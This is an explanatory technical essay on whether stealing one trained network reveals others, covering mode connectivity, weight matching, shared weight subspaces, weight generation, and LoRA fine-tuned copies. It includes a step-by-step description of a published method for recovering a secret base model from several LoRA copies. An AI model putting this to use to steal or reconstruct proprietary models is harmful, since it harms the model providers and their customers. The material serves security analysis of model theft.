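Transformers have more symmetries than plain networks, so reordering alone may miss the best alignment. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also allows rotations and other changes of basis, and reports paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained image transformers and between small language models. Mixture-of-experts models send each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, whose order is also arbitrary. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran and colleagues,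 2025) reports low barriers after matching both the experts and the units inside them.

A barrier that remains after matching doesn't disprove the conjecture, since a better ordering of the neurons may exist. ResNet50 has about 10^55,109 possible orderings, and Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. But they constructed a small network by hand with solutions that no reordering can connect. The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee low barriers, so they must depend on which solutions training finds.

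This evidence for the second view is weakest for the kind of network the car seller is likely to have. A road-sign classifier is probably a convolutional network of ordinary width, and researchers have had the most trouble removing the barrier between networks of that kind.

### How similar the weights are after matching

A low barrier means that the average of two networks works well. The matched weights are not nearly equal, so near-equality can't explain the low barrier. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured the distance between siblings before and after matching. The table gives their averages over five pairs, and its last column adds the cosine similarity that the reduction in distance implies.

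| Network and data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier after | Implied similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.167 | 0.13 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.183 | 0.33 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.033 | 0.36 |

A negative barrier means the averaged network did better than the originals. The implied similarity assumes the weight vectors of A and B have equal length and start out at right angles, as unrelated vectors would. If matching reduces the distance between them by a fraction f, their cosine similarity becomes 1 − (1 − f)².

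These figures put a rough limit on what A reveals about B's weights. Suppose an observer knows the right order and guesses that every weight in B is some fixed fraction of the matching weight in A. Compared with guessing zero everywhere, the best choice of fraction reduces the squared error by the square of the cosine similarity, which is about 2% for VGG11 and ResNet20 and 11% to 13% for the fully connected networks. A better method of guessing might reveal more, but this one leaves almost all of B unknown.

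Some of this similarity is also due to chance. Weight matching picks the best of an enormous number of ways to order the units, so it finds some resemblance even between random weights. In a layer of 512 units with 1,300 random weights each, a unit and its best match typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. The figures for the fully connected networks are well above that, so those siblings have something in common.

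Ito and colleagues also explain how averaging weights can work even when most of them disagree. A table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each of which turns one combination of inputs into one combination of outputs with a certain strength (the singular value). Across ten siblings, the strengths in the hidden layers were nearly identical, but the combinations differed. Matching mainly lined up the combinations in the strongest patterns.

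The signals that reach a layer lie mainly along its strong patterns, so the averaged network can still do roughly what the originals did even if the many weak patterns point in unrelated directions. In the two convolutional networks, even the strong patterns lined up only partly, with a score of at most about 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

A low barrier between two networks does not show that their weights are similar. The clearest evidence comes from another method, which ignores distance and searches directly for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. For VGG11, this method reduced the barrier to 0.06 while the distance rose from 799.5 to 799.8. For ResNet20, the barrier was 0.119 and the distance again rose very slightly.

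### Low barriers between unrelated networks

The height of a barrier can also overstate the conflict between two solutions. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found in *REPAIR* that the signals inside averaged networks weaken from layer to layer, until units in the deeper layers hardly respond to changes in the input. This happens because averaging imperfectly correlated signals reduces their variance. If the signals of two matched units have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, their average has only (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance, so a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of it. This loss may account for part of a barrier, and rescaling the signals can correct it.

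Very wide networks can be averaged without reordering their neurons. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged siblings this way and found that the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width until it was close to that of the originals. The table gives the accuracy lost by averaging, in percentage points.

| Network and data | Width | Lost without matching | Lost after weight matching |
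|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Weight matching made the average worse in three of the four cases, although the results varied a good deal between pairs. Shuffling the units at random before averaging did little harm.

The explanation is almost the opposite of the second view. Suppose that a layer of A has weights W_A and receives signals h_A, and that the same layer of B has W_B and h_B. In the averaged network, the layer computes

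½(W_A + W_B) · ½(h_A + h_B) = ¼(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + W_A h_B + W_B h_A).

The last two terms are interference, where one network's weights act on the other's signals. In a very wide layer, trained weights respond strongly to only a few of the many possible combinations of inputs. Two unrelated networks are unlikely to use the same combinations, so the interference terms are close to zero. The remaining terms add up what A and B would each have computed, so the averaged network acts like an ensemble of the two, running side by side in the same set of weights.

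The factor of ¼ in this calculation shrinks the output more in deeper networks. In a plain network with 11 layers, the final scores would be 1/1,024 of the average of A's and B's scores. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the network's confidence in its answers becomes far too low, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores before measuring the loss barrier. When they weakened weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, the networks used more of the available combinations and no longer averaged well.

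A later method uses reordering to get the same effect in narrower networks. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, choose the order P that makes the interference smallest, by minimising the average over inputs of

‖W_A P h_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ h_A‖².

Weight matching looks for units that do the same job and puts them in the same position. This method tries to keep the two networks from interfering with each other. The table compares the accuracy of the averaged networks, in percent.

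| Network and data | Originals | Stored order | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11 at normal width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20 at 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| ResNet-20 at 32× width, 100 classes | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

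The most striking case is VGG-11 at its normal width, where weight matching left a gap of six points and the new method closed it. The new method could therefore join the networks by a low-loss path without making them more alike.

The method even works on networks trained for different tasks. Ito and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits and another on images of clothing, reordered one of them, and added their weights together. The combined network's scores were almost exactly proportional to those from an ensemble of the two, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. A digit classifier is not a clothing classifier with its parts reordered, so being able to combine two networks this way is no evidence that they are the same solution.

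The second view could still hold for networks where matching does bring the weights closer, such as the fully connected ones. But a low barrier is weak evidence that two networks are similar unless someone also measures the weights or the units' signals. In the experiments that do measure the weights, the resemblance is modest at best.

### Whether one order suits all copies

A thief with several copies would like to sort each copy's units just once into a standard order, or canonical form, so that unit 17 does the same thing in every copy. The conjecture implies that such an order exists, because under it each network has one reordering that connects it with all the rest.

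The experiments mostly support a weaker claim. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that they show a suitable order of units exists for each pair of networks, but the order that fits A to B may not fit A to C. The paper offers some first evidence for the stronger claim by showing that the barriers among three networks fall as width increases. It also finds that a single order can align two networks throughout their training.

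The result also depends on the method of matching. Ito and colleagues (2024) aligned B and C separately with A, then compared them with each other. After weight matching, the strong patterns of B and C were partly aligned, although the two had not been matched directly. The barrier between them was also lower than with the method that minimises only the loss of the averaged network. Weight matching seems to find a resemblance shared by several runs, while the loss-based method finds an arrangement that suits one particular pair.

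### Architectures that fix each unit's job

An engineer can also design a network so that its units are not interchangeable. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, did this by freezing some of the weights at random values before training. The frozen weights are the same in every run but differ from unit to unit. Swapping two units would put their frozen weights in the wrong places, so the units can no longer be reordered freely.

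Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write this and several related designs as

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W,

where F and D are fixed tables that all runs share, W contains the weights that training adjusts, and ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. In the simplest case, D is 0 where a weight is frozen and 1 elsewhere, and F holds the frozen values.

Removing the exact symmetry is not enough to give each unit the same role in every run. If all the frozen weights are zero, each unit only loses some of its inputs. Bürgin and colleagues give the example of a missing pixel in an image: a unit can often recover its brightness from correlated pixels that it does receive. Two units that lack different inputs can therefore still fill each other's roles, and the random start determines which unit takes which role. In experiments with frozen weights of zero, the barrier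 between siblings in their stored order remained high, and reordering lowered it about as well as in ordinary networks.

Large frozen values, by contrast, push each unit strongly towards a particular role before training begins. Another unit would need much larger trained weights to take over that role. Because training favours small weights, the role tends to stay with the unit that needs the smallest weights to fill it. Bürgin and colleagues call this unit identifiable, because it has the same role across runs. With large enough frozen values, pairing units by position worked almost as well as the best pairing they could find. They could then average fully connected siblings without reordering the units, and this partly worked for residual networks too.

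The effect of averaging also depends on the data. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on artificial data whose inputs varied in a limited number of independent directions. With 2 directions, many units could exchange roles with little effect, and averaging two networks trained from different random starts lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points. With 8 directions the drop was 15.7 points, and with 32 it was 6.1.

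An observer who has one copy of such a network learns what each unit does in all the others. The frozen weights are part of the recipe, so they reveal nothing specific to B. Bürgin and colleagues established the correspondence through the units' signals and through barriers, so the trained weights may still differ considerably between copies. But a seller who relies on pieces of different copies not fitting together would give up the protection of a random order of units.

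The design also hurts the network's performance. The stronger the effect of the frozen weights, the less the network can learn useful features during training. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the trained part is small compared with the frozen part, a network with one hidden layer stays close to one with random, untrained features, and such networks cannot approximate certain functions well.

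## The third view: many runs share a structure from which a new one can be predicted

A thief who copies the network in one car has only a single sample of what the seller's training recipe produces, but with the networks from fifty cars, the thief could look for what they have in common. If trained weights always fall within one small region of the possible settings, knowing that region narrows down the weights in a fifty-first car.

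According to the third view, such a region exists and can be found by examining enough trained networks. This is compatible with the independence argument, because whatever the fifty networks share comes from the training recipe.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of this sort in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with the same architecture converge, layer by layer, on nearly the same low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of initialisation, task or data. A subspace is a flat region inside a larger space, such as a plane in a room. A layer with millions of weights is a point in a space with millions of dimensions. If the hypothesis is right, a few directions shared by all the networks, with one coefficient for each, describe that point quite well.

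In its simplest form, the method is principal component analysis:

1. Stack the weights of one layer from all the networks.
2. Subtract the mean, μ.
3. Find the direction in which the weights vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
4. Keep the top k directions, u₁ to u_k. Here k is either a fixed number, such as 16, or however many directions it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance.

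The rebuilt version of a layer with weights w is then

ŵ = μ + Σⱼ [uⱼ · (w − μ)] uⱼ.

The coefficients in square brackets are computed from w itself, so rebuilding a network tests whether a known network fits the subspace. A thief who doesn't have B can't compute its coefficients, and learns at most which directions combine to form B's weights.

Kaushik and colleagues applied the method to about 500 vision transformers, which classify images. The top 16 directions captured most of the variance. Models used to define the subspace scored 94.1% after rebuilding, down from 94.4%, while models left out of the calculation fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. The analysis excluded the first and last layers because they differ from task to task.

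The subspace also reduced the computation needed for training. Kaushik and colleagues froze the shared directions and trained only the coefficients for a new task, about 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million. Accuracy was 90.1% on an image dataset with 100 classes, compared with 92.8% for full training, and 90.1% on a dataset of flowers, compared with 98.8%. This method produces a working network for the task, but it requires training data and doesn't recover any particular existing network.

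### Which networks had separate starts

These results are relevant to sibling runs only if the networks started from different random weights. The table sorts the main collections of networks by their starting weights. "Held out" means that the network was not used to define the subspace.

| Collection | Networks | Starting point | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | About 500 | A shared base model | 91.3% accuracy | 87.8%, held out |
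| LLaMA3-8B language models | 50 | A shared base model | – | – |
| GPT-2 language models | 177 | Mostly a shared base model | – | – |
| Updates to Mistral-7B | 500 | A shared base model | 73.7 (text overlap score) | 72.3, held out |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | Separate | 81.0% accuracy | 77.9%, held out |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some separate, some fine-tuned | 3.208 (image quality score) | 3.204, held out |
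| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | Separate | 0.051 (distance from true shape) | 0.087 |

The models in the largest collections all come from shared base models. The paper's main text describes the vision transformers as having varied initialisations, and a figure caption calls them randomly initialised. But the appendix lists them as fine-tuned models under the name of a single public checkpoint. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so these models remain close to the base. When the method rebuilds one of them, the mean or the leading directions restore the base's weights, which may account for most of the rebuilt model's accuracy.

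The 500 Mistral-7B models are low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged and stores an update to each table as the product of two narrow tables, the factors B and A. Many pairs of factors give the same update, since BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible R. Kaushik and colleagues analysed the stored factors, and they acknowledge that the structure they found is in the factors and not necessarily in the update itself. The number of adapters also mattered. A subspace computed from 50 adapters scored 55.8 on new tasks, against 72.3 for one computed from 450.

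Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News made similar objections in the discussion *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025). One pointed out that the vision transformers were all fine-tuned from a single base model. Another argued that small image filters tend towards standard shapes whatever the data, because each filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels. A third observed that swapping two units changes a layer's principal directions without changing what the network computes, so fully independent networks could not share those directions exactly.

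### What the separately trained networks share

The nine ResNet-50 classifiers are better evidence, because each started from its own random weights and learned from a different dataset, ranging from photographs of places to medical scans. But Kaushik and colleagues analysed them differently, by splitting every layer into its filters and looking for patterns the filters shared. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so the shared directions lie in a space of only nine dimensions.

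A 3 × 3 filter therefore needs fewer than nine numbers to describe it. ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million of these filters. At the setting in the table, which keeps 80% of the variance, Kaushik and colleagues report about 2.1 million coefficients, or between one and two per filter. Nearly all the other filters are 1 × 1. Each is a single number with no spatial pattern to simplify, so rebuilding leaves their 12 million or so weights unchanged.

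A thief with eight of these classifiers could therefore learn what patterns to expect in the ninth one's filters. These patterns take up at most 81 numbers per layer. The thief would still not know the 2.1 million coefficients and 12 million other weights that make up the ninth classifier itself. Kaushik and colleagues consider nine networks too few for a good estimate of the subspace and expect more networks to improve it. A better estimate would make the expected patterns more accurate, but it would not reveal the coefficients.

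They did the same with the StyleGAN2 generators, replacing nine of the thirteen layers they considered. Image quality hardly changed, but an original generator and its rebuilt version produced noticeably different pictures from the same input. The similarity between the pictures was about 20 decibels, or a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range.

The 3D generators are the only collection in which Kaushik and colleagues decomposed whole weight matrices from networks that all had separate random starts. They kept enough directions to explain 95% of the variance. This ensures a fairly close fit even if the networks have nothing in common, so the result doesn't show that a small shared subspace exists.

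### What exchangeability rules out

A short calculation shows which directions separate runs can share. It relies on every order of the hidden units being equally likely under a standard initialisation and optimiser.

Suppose that a layer has n units and consider one weight from each, such as the bias. Across many runs, every unit's weight must have the same variance, v, because no position is special. Every pair of units must have the same covariance, c, for the same reason. The covariance table is therefore

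Σ = (v − c) I + c J,

where I is the identity matrix and J is a table filled with ones. This table has only two distinct eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal directions:

- v + (n − 1)c, along the direction in which all the weights rise and fall together;
- v − c, along each of the n − 1 remaining directions.

The weights may share a tendency to rise or fall together. Beyond that, the variance is spread evenly. A direction that isolates unit 17 has exactly as much variance as one that isolates unit 18, so principal component analysis can't rank one above the other.

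The same limit applies when each unit has many weights. The analysis can find a pattern of weights that is common within units, but the pattern comes in n − 1 versions with equal variance, because it could appear in any unit. In a middle layer of a plain network, both the rows and the columns of the weight table correspond to hidden units, so the variances take at most four different values. For a table of 512 × 512 weights, 511² = 261,121 directions have the same variance.

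This conflicts with the figures for vision transformers, which in their standard size have layers of 3,072 hidden units. If the averages across units vary no more than anything else, 16 directions can account for at most about 16/3,071, or 0.5%, of the variance among independent runs. Kaushik and colleagues found that 16 directions accounted for most of it.

A finite sample makes the top directions look more important than they are, but not by enough to explain these results. With each network treated as one point, 500 networks span at most 499 directions after subtracting the mean. If the networks were unrelated and their weights had about the same overall size, each direction would account for about 1/499 of the variance, so 16 directions would account for about 3%. That leaves the shared base model as the explanation for the vision transformers, perhaps helped by a few networks whose weights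 changed much more than the rest.

A small collection of networks can appear to share structure just because it is small. Twenty unrelated networks vary along at most 19 directions, so 16 of those directions would hold about 84% of the variance. Rebuilding a held-out network detects this. If the networks are unrelated, directions computed from the other nineteen will capture almost nothing of the twentieth.

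Kaushik and colleagues offer a theorem that two separate runs agree on a subspace in every layer. It assumes that each layer's weights settle into the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most. It also assumes that if two networks have similar subspaces in one layer, the inputs to their next layers have similar covariances.

The second assumption fails when B is A with its first hidden layer reordered. The two networks' first-layer subspaces are identical, but the next layer receives its signals in a different order. If the signals have covariance Σ in A, they have covariance PΣPᵀ in B, where P is the reordering matrix, and the two generally differ. Kaushik and colleagues say that this assumption need not hold for every architecture or way of training. Exchangeability implies that it will usually fail between separate runs unless someone first aligns the networks.

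### What exchangeability leaves open

The calculation doesn't prove that separate runs have little in common, because covariance can miss a similarity that is hidden by the order of the units. Suppose every run gives a layer of three units the same weights, 2, −1 and −1, but in a random order. Each weight has variance 2, and each pair has covariance −1, so the weights vary in two directions, with variance 3 in each. Principal component analysis would find no preferred direction between these two, even though every run produced the same network with its units reordered.

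Some parts of a network keep a fixed order across runs. A pixel at the left edge of an image is at the left edge for every network, and positions within a filter, words in a vocabulary and classes in an output layer are fixed in the same way. Separate runs can share directions along these axes. Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first layers of image classifiers often learned stripe-like filters, which is compatible with exchangeability. Their theorem also holds for the first layer, whose inputs arrive in a fixed order.

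The singular values of a weight table, which measure the strengths of the patterns in it, don't depend on the order of the units either. Ito and colleagues found them to be almost identical across sibling runs, so someone with the weights of a few runs could predict the singular values of the next. But a 512 × 512 table has 262,144 weights and only 512 singular values, and predicting those would not reveal the patterns they belong to.

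Transformers can have further symmetries, including the changes of basis that Zhao and colleagues catalogue. Where every rotation is a symmetry, and both the initialisation and the optimiser treat all rotations alike, all directions along the axis that indexes units have equal variance, including the average across units.

A thief could get around the limit by putting the units of all the stolen copies into a matching order before computing the shared directions. Success would depend on how similar the networks are after weight matching, and for ordinary image classifiers that similarity was small.

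### Generating weights from collections of networks

Engineers have also trained neural networks to produce the weights of other networks. There are two main approaches.

A hypernetwork takes a description of a task or an architecture and outputs a full set of weights. Developers typically train it by running the resulting network on example data and adjusting the hypernetwork to reduce the error. This training favors any weights that give low error, even if they differ from those a particular training run would reach.

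Diffusion over weights adapts a method used in image generators. The developers collect trained networks, add random noise to their weights, and train a model to remove the noise. The model then starts from pure noise and turns it into a new set of weights step by step.

Even a perfect generator of this kind would not reveal B. It would draw new networks with the same probabilities as the recipe, so each one would be equivalent to another sibling run, produced without a new training run but as independent of B as A is.

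Existing generators fall well short of this. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, examined four representative methods and found that they worked largely by memorisation, producing copies of the networks in the training collection or, at best, simple blends of them. Adding noise to existing weights or averaging several networks worked at least as well for producing networks that were both different and accurate. Changes associated with less memorisation in image generators did not solve the problem.

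Symmetry may be part of the reason. Even a large collection of trained networks contains only a tiny fraction of the equivalent orderings of their units. A generator that treats weights as an ordinary list of numbers would have to learn that all the other orderings are equally good.

Collections of networks are easier to model when they share a starting point. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) uses more than 60,000 versions of one image generator, each fine-tuned to depict a different person, and models their weights as a subspace. Because every version starts from the same base, the weight at a given position plays much the same role in each, so the limit on independent runs doesn't apply.

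### Carrying one run's training over to another

Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, tries to predict where training would take a specific second network, B, without carrying it out. The method starts with B's initial weights b₀ and a complete record of run A, from its initial weights a₀ to its final weights a_T.

The method assumes that some reordering π of A's units turns each of A's steps into approximately the step that B would take:

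π(aₜ − aₜ₋₁) ≈ bₜ − bₜ₋₁.

If this holds at every step, the steps add up to

b_T ≈ b₀ + π(a_T − a₀).

B's final weights are then its own starting weights plus A's total change, with the units reordered. The assumption is only about the changes, so the two sets of starting weights can still be quite different.

The difficulty is finding π without B's training steps. Chijiwa uses the gradient, the list of corrections that training would make to the weights at a given point. The algorithm repeats three operations:

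1. Feed a batch of training data to both networks and calculate their gradients at every point reached so far.
2. Find the reordering that brings A's gradients closest to B's. This is an assignment problem like the one in weight matching.
3. Apply A's steps to B in that order, going one step further than before.

The whole procedure takes a few dozen gradient calculations, far fewer than a training run.

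Chijiwa proves that a suitable reordering exists at the start of training for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a standard random initialisation. If the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability some reordering makes the difference between the two expected gradients as small as desired, relative to their size. Intuitively, a very wide layer contains so many random units that nearly every unit in A has a close counterpart in B. The width required may grow very quickly with the number of inputs, because each extra input adds another weight that has to match closely.

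The theorem covers only the first step, so Chijiwa also measured the cosine similarity between reordered updates during training. In networks with one hidden layer, the similarity rose with width. In modern architectures, the assumption held only weakly and may have failed after hundreds of steps. The similarity depended mainly on the architecture and on whether training started from random or pre-trained weights, and much less on the dataset. These measurements used the best reordering Chijiwa could find from both training records, and someone trying to predict B would not have both.

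The transferred networks nevertheless classified images with non-trivial accuracy before any training of their own, and training them further was significantly faster than starting from scratch. The update therefore carried over useful information, but this doesn't show that the method found the weights B would have reached by ordinary training. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny differences early in training can lead to different solutions, so an approximate forecast is unlikely to match B's weights exactly.

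The method also needs b₀. Someone who steals a finished network from a car doesn't normally get its initial weights, and without b₀ the thief has nothing to add A's update to.

### Moving updates between base models

The starting weights are often public when a company fine-tunes an existing model. Suppose that two developers have separately trained and released base models A₀ and B₀, and that a company fine-tunes A₀ to produce A. Someone who gets hold of A can subtract A₀ to obtain the company's update, then try to apply it to the other base:

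B₀ + π(A − A₀).

Chijiwa tried this kind of transfer between pre-trained image classifiers, and the new network again reached non-trivial accuracy before being trained directly. When the original base generalised poorly to new images, so did its fine-tuned version, but transferring the update to a better base produced a network that generalised better. The transferred network therefore depends on its new base and isn't just a rearranged copy of A.

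The reordering matters because the update is a list of changes to particular units. If unit 17 detects wheels in A₀ and sky in B₀, adding the update in its stored order would apply a correction for wheels to the sky detector. When two fine-tuning runs share a base model, this mismatch doesn't arise, and their updates can be almost parallel. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on the same data with six methods. Three methods produced updates with cosine similarities of at least 0.97, but a fourth, which learns from preferences between answers, moved the weights in a largely unrelated direction.

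## What changes when the copies share a base model

The car seller in the earlier examples trains every network from its own random start. For a large language model this would be far too expensive, so a provider who wants a different model for each customer normally trains one base model and fine-tunes a copy of it for each of them. The independence argument does not cover these copies, because they all start from the same trained weights. If W₀ stands for the base model's weights, two customers' copies are

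A = W₀ + Δ_A and B = W₀ + Δ_B,

where Δ_A and Δ_B are the updates. A thief who copies A gets W₀ in a slightly altered form, and with it most of B. The units are in the same order too, because both copies inherit it from the base model. The thief lacks only B's update.

### Low-rank updates

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. Many developers instead train low-rank adapters (LoRA), like those in the Mistral-7B collection, because they need much less memory. W₀ stays frozen, and each table of weights becomes

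W = W₀ + (α/r) UV.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then U has d rows and r columns, and V has r rows and k columns. The rank r is usually small, such as 8 or 16, and α scales the update. (U and V are usually called B and A, but here those letters name the networks.) Each row of V defines one weighted combination of the layer's inputs, and the matching column of U defines how that combination changes the outputs, so a rank-16 update is the sum of 16 such pairs. Training normally starts with random numbers in V and zeros in U, so the copy is identical to the base model at first.

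For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, the sizes are:

- full table: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers;
- update: 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.

The update has 1/128 as many numbers as the table. At 16 bits per number, the table takes up about 34 megabytes and the update about a quarter of a megabyte.

After training, the provider can add the update to W₀ and store only the sum. All 16.8 million weights may then differ from the base model's, but 131,072 numbers still determine the differences. The difference between two such copies has rank at most 32, so a thief who has A needs at most 262,144 more numbers to turn A's table into B's.

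An update that takes few numbers to describe can still be strong. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, used LoRA to adapt a large model to predict people's brain activity. The strongest pattern in their updates was 0.6 to 0.8 times as strong as the strongest pattern in the frozen table. But a table has thousands of patterns, and a rank-16 update has 16. If a 4,096 × 4,096 table held random numbers, the strength of its strongest pattern would be about 1/32 of the table's overall length. Sixteen patterns at 0.8 of that strength would give the update a length of

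0.8 × √16 / 32 = 0.1

relative to the table. Two copies with unrelated updates of this size would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Trained tables have a few unusually strong patterns, so the real figure may be lower. It is still likely to be far above the 0.13 implied by the weight-matching results of Ito and colleagues for separately trained convolutional networks.

### How long the link lasts

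Further training does not easily erase a shared origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* applied its permutation test to Llama 2 and Llemma, a language model for mathematics derived from Llama 2 through Code Llama, a programming model. Llemma had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, an increase of 37.5%. The p-value was still about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest the software could report. Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from the company Mistral, gave the same result when compared with the Llama 2 model of the same size.

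The models' outputs were a less reliable guide to their origin. Code Llama was derived from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of the original Llama, which had a separate random start.

Even replacing a layer did not hide the relationship. The researchers took a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and replaced one of its feed-forward layers with one twice as wide, which they trained from random weights to imitate the original. They repeated this separately for each of the 32 layers. The paper's second test, which does not depend on the order of the units, detected the relationship every time.

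A tiny p-value shows that units in the descendant still correspond to units in the ancestor, which could be true even if the weights had moved a long way. The estimate of 0.99 above applies to light fine-tuning and may not hold for a model like Llemma.

### Recovering the base from several copies

If the base model is public, a thief can subtract it from A and obtain A's update exactly. Keeping the base model secret may not protect it, because several LoRA copies together can reveal it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) demonstrated this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, using only the copies' merged weights, without training data or running the models.

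The method looks for a single table that differs from every copy by a low-rank update. Two copies are not enough to identify the true base. Suppose the updates have rank 1, the first copy adds 1 to the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 base table, and the second adds 1 to the bottom-right entry. A false base with 1 added to both entries would fit equally well, since subtracting 1 from one of those entries gives either copy. A third copy that adds 1 to all four entries of the true base rules out this false base, because the difference between the third copy and the false base has rank 2.

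For each table, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Take the average of all the copies as a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each copy and keep only the r strongest patterns in the difference. These are the estimated updates.
3. Subtract each estimated update from its copy and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

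The attack works better when the attacker starts with a low rank and raises it in stages. The attacker can work out the ranks from the copies, since the difference between two copies has a rank no greater than the sum of their updates' ranks. This method gave the correct ranks every time in hundreds of combinations.

The table gives the typical error per weight, calculated from the mean squared errors that Horwitz and colleagues report. It compares the true base with a single copy, the average of the copies, and the recovered base.

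| Model | Copies used | Single copy | Average of copies | Recovered base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 5 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on conversations | 12 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on preferences | 8 | 0.00001 | 0.000004 | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

In every case, the recovered base weights were thousands of times closer to the true ones than those of any ordinary copy. The Stable Diffusion copies came from a public marketplace, so the method also works on models fine-tuned outside a lab. For Mistral-7B, the calculation took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

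A thief who steals five or ten customers' copies may therefore be able to recover the base model that the provider used to make every customer's copy. The thief can then subtract the base from each stolen copy to obtain its update.

Full fine-tuning makes recovery harder because the updates need not have low rank, so the second step can no longer separate them from the base. Horwitz and colleagues left this case open and thought it was probably the hardest. Averaging still helps a little. If the updates are unrelated and of equal length, the average of n copies is √n times closer to the base than a single copy, so getting ten times closer takes 100 copies. But averaging can't remove what all the updates share, such as the effect of safety training the provider gave every copy.

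### Updates that differ only in their seed

Knowing the base model and A's update does not necessarily help a thief find B's update. The clearest measurement comes from Ying and colleagues, who trained the same kind of rank-16 adapter 15 times on one base model, changing only the seed. Across the 105 pairs, the updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.026. The distance between two updates was 1.396 times the length of one.

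The distance follows from the cosine. For two updates of equal length ‖Δ‖ and cosine similarity c,

‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖² = ‖Δ‖² + ‖Δ‖² − 2c‖Δ‖² = 2(1 − c)‖Δ‖².

With a cosine similarity of c = 0.026 between A's and B's updates, the relative distance between them is √(2 × 0.974) ≈ 1.396, compared with √2 ≈ 1.414 for updates at right angles. Estimating B's update as a fixed multiple of A's could reduce the squared error by at most c², or about 0.07%.

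The updates would be almost this dissimilar even if the data pushed both copies in exactly the same direction. Let G be the change that the data call for in the full table. At the start of training U is zero, so the first step changes only U, and the update is proportional to

G VᵀV.

This keeps only the part of G that acts on the 16 random combinations of inputs in V. Another run draws its own V, so it keeps a different part of the same G. With 4,096 inputs, the expected cosine similarity between the two results is about 16/4,096, or 0.004. Ying and colleagues give the same basic explanation: V is random and changes little during training, so the updates point in different directions regardless of what they compute.

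This protection therefore comes from LoRA's random factor. Full fine-tuning has no such factor, and two copies trained on the same data could have updates as close to parallel as some of those that Nikolich and colleagues compared. A provider who used the same V for every customer would also lose some of the protection. A thief could subtract the base from one stolen copy to learn which 16 combinations of inputs its update uses, and the other copies would use nearly the same ones.

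The adapters that Ying and colleagues trained were much more alike in what they did. The table shows the agreement between seeds at successive stages of the computation. Every row compares the changes that fine-tuning made, so similarity that comes directly from the shared base doesn't count.

| What fine-tuning changed | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| The weights | 0.026 |
| The output of a single adapted module | 0.151 |
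| The signals after one layer | 0.355 |
| The signals after 16 layers | 0.595 |
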